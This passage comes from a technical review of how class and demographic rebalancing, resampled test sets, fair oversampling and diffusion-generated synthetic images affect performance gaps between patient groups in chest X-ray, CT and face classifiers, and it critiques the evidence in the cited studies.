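The figures only weakly support Panić's conclusion that moderate undersampling often gives the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. The losses are substantial, and the smallest standard deviation among more than 30 versions will be low partly by chance. The analysis gives no error bars, so the small increase from 0.20 to 0.22 after oversampling may also be noise. The larger pattern in UTKFace is more informative because it shows that the smallest group in the data can have the lowest error. Giving such a group more weight doesn't help the groups with higher error.

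Some interventions narrow a gap mainly by improving results for the worst-off group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies for chest X-ray networks, including weighted sampling that balances demographic groups. Its preferred method keeps the trained network and replaces only the final layer with XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees. After mitigation, the miss rate for pleural effusion fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for white women and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black women, and rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian women. The largest difference fell by 1.3 points, 1.0 of which came from better results for the worst-off group. The gap in false positive rates also fell, from 1.5 to 0.7 points, so the improvement looks genuine. But the rates are reported without intervals, and miss rates around 15% don't fit the stated aim of finding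 more than 95% of cases. The example doesn't show what weighted sampling would have achieved alone.

### How the test set can create or hide a gap

Before-and-after audits need a fixed test set, but the size of the gap still depends on who is in it. Suppose that a network mistakes 30% of ill patients under 50 for healthy and 15% of older ones, whatever their race. If half of the ill patients in group A are under 50 but only a quarter of those in group B, the FPR for "no finding" will be 22.5% in group A and 18.75% in group B. The network treats patients of the same age identically, and there is still a gap of almost 4 points. In general,

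FPR(a) = Σ w(k | a) FPR(a, k)

where k is an age band and w(k | a) is the share of the group's negatives in that band. The same holds for the TPR, and for any other trait that affects how hard an image is to classify.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, measured how much differences in age and disease rates between racial groups affect performance gaps in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Black patients are on average 5 to 8 years younger than white and Asian patients in CheXpert and 2 to 5 years younger in MIMIC-CXR, and young patients tend to get higher scores for "no finding". The researchers left the networks unchanged and drew new test sets with equal numbers from each race, similar ages and equal disease rates.

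| Rate and test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, FPR: CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| No finding, FPR: CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| No finding, FPR: MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| No finding, FPR: MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, TPR: CheXpert, original | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| Pleural effusion, TPR: CheXpert, resampled | 78% | 80% | 72% |
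| Pleural effusion, TPR: MIMIC-CXR, original | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Pleural effusion, TPR: MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 85% | 82% | 80% |

After rebalancing, the gap in false positives for "no finding", where a false positive means a missed illness, disappeared on CheXpert and shrank from 8 points to 2 on MIMIC-CXR. For pleural effusion, the networks still detected a smaller share of cases in Black patients. Age and disease rates therefore explain most of the "no finding" gap but little of the pleural effusion gap.

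A gap that disappears when the test set is resampled may still harm patients. A hospital needs the original test set to know who is at risk, because it shows how many errors each group receives. In CheXpert, the network still wrongly clears more of the ill Black patients. The hospital also needs the resampled set to choose a remedy, since it shows whether patients of different races but similar ages get different errors. If age is the cause, balancing the training data by race is unlikely to help much.

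Resampling the CheXpert test set also either revealed or created a gap between the sexes. The TPR for "no finding" was 79% for both sexes in the original test set, but 78% for women and 82% for men after the set was balanced for race, age and disease. The published intervals for these figures don't overlap, but they are probably too narrow, because drawing the same X-rays repeatedly adds no information about other patients. For example, the interval for Black patients shrank from 80–88% to 80–82% after resampling, although the test set contained only 312 X-rays of Black patients with "no finding".

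Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other collection. "No finding" applies to 9% of the training images in CheXpert and 31% in MIMIC-CXR, and images of Black patients make up 7% and 18%. The researchers set each network's threshold to give an overall FPR of 20%, which removes the effect of any shift in scores shared by all groups. On the CheXpert test set, the FPR for Black patients was 23% with either network, against 20% for white patients. On MIMIC-CXR, it was 25% with either network, against 19%. Training on data with a very different class ratio and racial mix left these gaps almost unchanged. The two hospitals differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of resampling, but it is further evidence that class balancing mostly has the same effect as moving the threshold.

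With some measures, the makeup of the test set can create a gap even more directly. Mottez and colleagues compare groups by the area under the precision–recall curve. For a classifier that guesses at random, this area equals the share of positives. In CheXpert, 18.3% of Black patients' X-rays and 11.5% of white patients' X-rays show an enlarged heart, so guessing would produce a gap of 6.8 points in Black patients' favour. With a real network, this difference in prevalence can offset or exaggerate a gap in how well the network ranks the images within each group.

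### How the operating point can imitate harm

Resampling usually changes how often a classifier predicts "positive", which can look like harm to a group even when the classifier separates the classes better. Suppose 15% of a group is positive, and a lower threshold raises the TPR from 40% to 70% and the FPR from 5% to 20%. Accuracy falls from 86.8% to 78.5% because most people in the group are negative, but balanced accuracy rises from 67.5% to 75%.

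Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, demonstrates the problem on American census records, with tasks such as predicting income and employment. One of the methods compared, threshold optimisation, sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise both TPR and FPR. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both in the population and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell by only 5.7 and 3.2 points, respectively, so much of the apparent damage to the worst-off combination was a change of operating point.

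The remaining loss is real, and Tomar classifies it as levelling down because the population lost at least as much as the worst-off combination. This happens because equalised odds requires all groups to share the same true and false positive rates. Those rates have to be attainable even for the group whose classes are hardest to separate, so groups with better ROC curves have to give up part of their advantage.

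Class balancing moves a classifier's operating point, so an audit that compares only accuracy will tend to show the largest losses in groups with few positives. Comparing true positive rates and false positive rates separately, at matched thresholds, avoids this mistake.

### Intersections and attributes that nobody recorded

A method can narrow the gaps by race and by sex and still make results worse for a combination of the two, such as Black women. Tomar examined 31,154 cases in which a method had reduced a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point. A case counted as worse if the gap between combinations of race and sex grew or if accuracy fell for the worst-off combination. This happened in 94.2% of cases with threshold optimisation and 29.6% of those with reweighing, which applies the joint-balancing formula that Schrouff and colleagues use.

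The second figure might seem alarming without a baseline, so Tomar repeated ordinary training with different random seeds and applied the same count to reruns that happened to reduce a race or sex gap. The combinations fared worse in 55.0% of these cases, so reweighing harmed them less often than chance variation between reruns did. With balanced accuracy instead of accuracy, the figures were 74.6% for threshold optimisation, 26.0% for reweighing and 50.2% for reruns. The baseline is somewhat too high because each rerun also drew a different sample of records, so the advantage of reweighing may be smaller than it looks. Tomar used logistic regression and random forests, and results could differ for images because large networks can memorise small subgroups.

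*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) examined five face datasets and found that all of them, even the most balanced ones, under-represented some combinations of age, race and gender. Networks trained on the two most balanced datasets still misclassified women more often than men.

Tomar's experiments don't address the harder problem of attributes that nobody recorded. They hide some or all of the race and sex labels during training but use the complete labels for evaluation. The audit's choice of method changed in 37.3% of cases when labels were missing, compared with 53.8% between reruns with complete labels. These figures measure how stable the recommendation is, but they don't show what happens to people who differ in an attribute that is also missing from the evaluation, such as disability.

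Evidence from images is indirect. On MIMIC-CXR, Lin and colleagues' ranking method, which does not use resampling, narrowed the gap between age groups by 36% and between the sexes by 35%, but widened the gap between races by 32%. A method can therefore reduce gaps on some attributes and still fail on another. Haupt and colleagues compared only women and men, so the eight additional false alarms among men could be spread evenly across ages or occur mostly among older men.

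A developer can estimate the risk to groups defined by unrecorded attributes by treating a recorded attribute as unknown. With CheXpert, for instance, one could balance the training data by class or by sex without using age, then compare TPR and FPR for young and old patients before and after. If a gap opened, rebalancing might also open gaps for attributes that really are unrecorded. If none opened, that would offer only limited reassurance, because an unrecorded attribute may be more closely related than age to the disease or to how the images look.

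## Balancing class and group together, with real or synthetic images

Class balancing changes the demographic mix because it gives every image in the rare class the same extra weight. A developer who knows the sex of everyone in the training set can instead weight each cell (a combination of class and sex) separately. This removes the side effect for sex, but not for age or any other attribute left out of the weighting. Most of the extra weight then goes to the smallest cell. In CelebA, 1,387 blond men have to count as much as tens of thousands of other people, so the result depends heavily on whether the developer repeats their images, discards other people's or creates new ones.

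### Fair oversampling

Dablain and colleagues enlarge only the rare class, but by a different amount in each group. Their method, Fair Oversampling, adds examples until each group has as many members in the rare class as in the common one:

new examples for group a = n(common class, a) − n(rare class, a)

In CelebA, Fair Oversampling would add 48,749 blond women and 65,487 blond men. Oversampling by class alone would add the same total, 114,236, but only about 6,500 of them would be men. With Fair Oversampling, half of the women and half of the men would be blond, so the odds ratio between sex and blond hair would fall from 15.4 to 1. The method does not require equal numbers of women and men, and here women would make up 51.7% of the data.

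The new examples come from interpolation, as in SMOTE. The program picks a random example B from the cell it is enlarging, finds the five most similar examples and picks one of them, N. It then draws a random number R between 0 and 1 and places the new example on the line between the two:

new example = B + R (N − B)

The paper's pseudocode has B − N, which is probably a mistake because it would put the new example on the far side of B from N. In the cell that needs the most new examples, N can come from either group as long as it belongs to the right class. Dablain and colleagues found that mixing the groups this way reduced the gaps.

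They tested the method on three tables of personal records. These are the results for predicting high incomes from census data with a support vector machine, a simple classifier. The gaps are between men and women, in percentage points:

| Training data | Balanced accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 31.1 | 6.7 |
| Class balancing (SMOTE) | 80.4% | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Joint balancing by weights | 76.7% | 1.0 | 11.7 |
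| Fair Oversampling | 79.4% | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Class balancing left the TPR gap almost unchanged and more than quadrupled the FPR gap. Fair Oversampling closed most of both gaps and kept nearly all of the improvement in balanced accuracy. On German credit records, however, class balancing with SMOTE narrowed both gaps for the same classifier.

Sonoda (2023), in *Fair Oversampling Technique using Heterogeneous Clusters*, points out that interpolation adds little variety to a very small cell, because every new example falls between existing ones. Sonoda therefore pairs each example with one from a neighbouring cell. To create a new example of a blond man, the method would combine an existing one with an example of either a blond woman or a non-blond man. It limits how far the new example can be from the original so that it still resembles a blond man.

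Sonoda compared the methods on five tabular datasets, with three simple classifiers for each. SMOTE increased the equalized-odds disparity in 8 of the 15 comparisons and reduced it in 7, a more mixed result than the paper's conclusion that SMOTE severely compromises fairness. Sonoda's method reduced the disparity in all 15, but balanced accuracy fell in 9 of them. The largest fall was from 82.4% to 75.9%, in predicting which communities have high crime rates. The paper doesn't report each group's error rates, so some of the reductions in disparity may be levelling down.

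Neither paper tested images, and interpolation is hard to transfer to them. A record halfway between a 30-year-old with two previous offences and a 40-year-old with four describes a plausible 35-year-old with three. The average of two photographs is a double exposure. Interpolation makes more sense in the features that a network computes before its last layer, where similar pictures lie close together. But the new examples can then train only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum w of the features:

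w · (B + R (N − B)) = (1 − R) w · B + R w · N

The new example's score always lies between those of the two originals. Interpolation can therefore give blond men more weight, but it can't add kinds of blond men missing from the training set.

### Choosing the mix by trial

Fair Oversampling fixes the size of each cell in advance. Ma, Zhang and Zhang instead search for the best sizes with a procedure called ACASA (Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation). It starts with no synthetic examples. At each step, it tries adding some to one cell or removing some, and trains a classifier for each option.

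To compare the options, Ma, Zhang and Zhang split the real data into several parts. They fit the generator and the classifier on all parts but one, measure the TPR gap and the error rate on the remaining part, with no synthetic examples included, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. They reject every option that raises the error rate by more than a set tolerance (one percentage point in their simulation). From the rest, they choose the option with the smallest TPR gap if it improves on the current gap by more than 0.3 points. If no option qualifies, they search more widely around the current mix and stop only if that fails too.

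The search can beat exact balance because equal numbers do not make the two groups' positives equally easy to recognise. In the earlier two-group example, where group B's scores average one point lower in each class, equal weight for all four cells puts the best threshold at 0.5. Doubling the weight of group B's positives lowers it to 0.12:

| Weights | TPR gap | FPR gap | Accuracy, four equal cells |
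|---|---|---|---|
| All four cells equal | 0.24 | 0.24 | 81.2% |
| Group B's positives doubled | 0.16 | 0.32 | 79.9% |

The unequal weights give a smaller TPR gap but cause a gap shift, raising group A's FPR from 0.31 to 0.45. ACASA would accept this change if its tolerance were slightly above one point, because neither of its criteria includes the FPR gap.

Imperfect generators are another reason to avoid exact balance. In CelebA, making the four cells equal would require 70,242 synthetic blond men, a quarter of the enlarged dataset, from a generator whose training data included 1,387 real ones. In the theory of Ma, Zhang and Zhang, a generator's error in each cell is weighted in proportion to the number of synthetic examples added there, so errors matter most in the smallest cell, where the generator has the fewest real examples to learn from.

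They tested ACASA on simulated data with 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 and 3,000 in group B. The averages over 200 runs were:

| Method | TPR gap (points) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 28.0 | 61.9% | 0.771 |
| Equal cells, by weights | 23.6 | 73.5% | 0.792 |
| Equal cells, by SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6% | 0.813 |
| ACASA, by weights | 16.7 | 73.1% | 0.806 |
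| ACASA, by SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3% | 0.821 |

ACASA reduced the gap about twice as much as equal cells did with SMOTE, and accuracy was almost the same. The classifiers also had a higher AUROC, meaning they ranked people better. On the COMPAS records, with sex as the group, ACASA again had smaller TPR gaps than equal cells. When the researchers then set a separate threshold for each sex, classifiers trained with equal cells sometimes predicted worse than those trained without balancing.

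Both experiments used logistic regression, which trains quickly. With an image network, each option would require several full training runs. The search also needs enough real positives in the smallest cell. With only 47, the measured TPR would be uncertain by about 15 points either way, and the search results might mostly reflect chance.

### Half a million synthetic X-rays

Researchers now often create whole images with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text description. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* adapted one such model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The resulting generator, RoentGen-v2, takes as input a patient's age, race and sex, along with the radiologist's summary of the findings.

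The researchers generated a synthetic X-ray from every summary in the training set for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They kept 565,154 images, more than eight times the number of real ones. They used the same summaries for every group, so each disease was roughly as common in one group as in another, which removed the association between disease and group. Rare diseases stayed rare, however, because the method balanced the groups within each disease but did not balance the diseases against each other.

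They then trained disease classifiers on the 66,760 real images alone, on real and synthetic images mixed together, or on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards (pretraining). The average AUROCs were:

| Test set | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
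| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Pretraining helped on all four outside datasets, and mixing helped on three. The next table shows how pretraining changed the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. The underdiagnosis gap is again the gap in false positive rate for "no finding".

| Test set and groups | AUROC gap | Underdiagnosis gap |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and race | 0.149 → 0.149 | 0.260 → 0.210 |
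| CheXpert, sex and race | 0.051 → 0.038 | 0.123 → 0.099 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and age | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.614 → 0.519 |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.114 → 0.085 | 0.434 → 0.346 |
| NIH, sex and age | 0.210 → 0.168 | 0.349 → 0.269 |
| PadChest, sex and age | 0.295 → 0.315 | 0.603 → 0.490 |

AUROC rose for nearly every group, so the AUROC gaps did not shrink through worse performance in the better-off groups. On PadChest, all eight groups improved but the gap widened slightly, by an amount well within the uncertainty.

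The underdiagnosis gaps are harder to interpret. If a network predicts "no finding" less often, it misses fewer illnesses in every group, which can shrink the gap, but it also produces more false alarms for healthy patients. The paper doesn't report how often the networks correctly classified healthy patients in each group. The smallest underdiagnosis gaps by sex and age came from networks trained only on synthetic images, which had a lower AUROC on MIMIC-CXR than networks trained on real images. This suggests that part of the improvement came from a different operating point.

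It is also unclear whether the demographic balance helped. The real-only networks started with training on everyday photographs, while the pretrained ones had already been trained on half a million X-rays. Separating the effect of balance from that of X-ray pretraining would have required another network pretrained on synthetic X-rays with the natural mix of patients.

### Balance or simply more images?

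Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, ran this comparison on CT scans of the chest, where the task was to recognise COVID-19. They generated 2,000 images for each of 20 cells, which combined two sexes, five age bands and the diagnosis. They measured performance by the correlation (phi) between predicted and true diagnoses, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing:

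| Training data | Mean of 10 groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Class-balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| All real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic first, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Class subsetting slightly improved performance on the worst group but lowered average performance. Adding balanced synthetic images to all the real ones improved both. With only 500 real images, training on the same mixture worked less well than training on the real images alone, probably because the network learned the generator's peculiarities.

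When Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained on synthetic images with the natural mix of patients, the results were about 0.12 lower than with balanced ones. But the balanced set also had equal numbers of patients with and without COVID-19, so the benefit may have come from class balancing. The balance across ages is also doubtful, because a separate classifier recognised the requested age band in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic images, when guessing would give 20%.

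The most striking result, that 585 real images can outperform 58,499, excludes the 62,829 other real images used to train the generator. No classifier in the comparison trained directly on those images. According to the paper's description of its data, they also belong to the test set, so the synthetic images may contain information about the test patients. This would favour every classifier that used synthetic images.

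### When the rarest cells get the worst images

A generator learns from the same unbalanced data as a classifier, so it may produce its worst images for the groups that most need synthetic data. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) call this the imbalanced generator problem. In their MIMIC-CXR training data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have between 47 and 92 images, from as few as 26 patients. Some combinations of these traits with a rare disease have no images, so there are none to repeat.

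RoentGen-v2 provides direct evidence of such failures. Its developers checked every generated image with classifiers for sex, race and age, and retried failed requests up to three times before abandoning them. The published totals imply that they abandoned 37% of the requests for Asian patients and less than 0.2% for each other group. Asian patients had the fewest real images, at 2,452. But Hispanic patients had only 5,521 and almost no abandoned requests, so rarity may not fully explain the gap. Errors by the race classifier may also have contributed.

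CompDiff tries to solve the problem by learning age, sex and race separately and then combining them. A generator trained on X-rays of old patients, Asian patients and women could then produce an X-ray of an old Asian woman even if the training data contained none. The researchers removed 16 such combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and compared the generated images with real ones. For all 16 combinations, CompDiff's images were closer to the real ones than those of a RoentGen-v2 model trained on the same data. Two radiologists rated the realism of the images from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.17 for CompDiff, 2.36 for RoentGen-v2 and 4.92 for real X-rays.

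The effect on classifiers was much smaller. Training only on CompDiff's images instead of RoentGen-v2's raised the average AUROC on MIMIC-CXR from 0.785 to 0.796. With pretraining, the group that did worst with RoentGen-v2's images usually did better with CompDiff's. Some of this improvement is expected by chance, because a group picked for its low result in one run tends to do better in another.

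Oh, Koh and Jeong (2026), in *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification*, found that when a generator has few examples of a class, its images often lack the details that identify the class and look alike even when the text descriptions differ. A classifier could memorise such images much as it memorises repeated photographs. Filtering out poor images may help. Jiang, Subedar and Tickoo (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification*, did this for skin lesions and reported an improvement of more than 28% on the rarest class. Neither study measured gaps between demographic groups.

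*FairGen* (2026) found that synthetic images can widen or narrow the gap between groups. Adding images from ordinary Stable Diffusion increased the TPR gap from 7.56 to 8.19 on skin photographs and from 1.68 to 1.87 on brain scans, but reduced it from 0.61 to 0.43 on chest X-rays. FairGen's generator, which also uses physicians' preferences, narrowed gaps by improving results for the worse-off group. In one comparison, it raised the AUROC for men from 0.71 to 0.74.

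Synthetic images can also help measure a gap when a cell has few real test images. In the nine rarest combinations, which had 6 to 47 real test X-rays each, estimates of one classifier's AUROC from those X-rays were off by 0.074 on average. Estimates from a larger set of CompDiff images were off by 0.023. In common combinations, the real images gave more accurate estimates. A developer who used the same generator for training and testing could overlook its mistakes, because the classifier would have learned them too.

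### Repeating, discarding and generating

For CelebA, the ways of giving all four cells equal weight compare as follows:

| | Repeating | Discarding | Interpolating features | Generating images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images used | 162,770 | 5,548 | 162,770 | 162,770 |
| Source of extra blond men | The same 1,387, about 52 times each | None needed | Mixtures of the 1,387 | 70,242 synthetic images |
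| Main risk | Memorising the few blond men | Losing variety in the other cells | No new kinds of blond men | Faulty or repetitive images |
| Who needs demographic labels | Everyone in the training set | Everyone in the training set | Everyone in the training set | Everyone in the generator's training set |

None of the image experiments above compares repeating, discarding and generating images on the same data. The earlier CelebA results suggest that discarding is safer than repeating when training runs long, but it also makes the result depend on which images remain. *SAGE* (2026) retrained the last layer of a network on either a balanced real subset or a balanced synthetic set, and attributes part of the difference in worst-group accuracy to which real images remained by chance.

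Only generated images can add information that the training set lacks, because a pretrained generator has learned from many other pictures. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) warns that the generator can also introduce its own biases. The developer can't detect these by counting the images in each combination of class and group, since a synthetic dataset can have equal counts even if its "patients over 80" look like 60-year-olds.

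Synthetic images can also let a hospital train on demographically balanced data without collecting demographic labels itself. RoentGen-v2 and its balanced X-rays are public, so a hospital that doesn't record race could pretrain a classifier on those images and then fine-tune it on its own X-rays. It would still need to know the race of the patients in a test set to find out whether the performance gap had shrunk.
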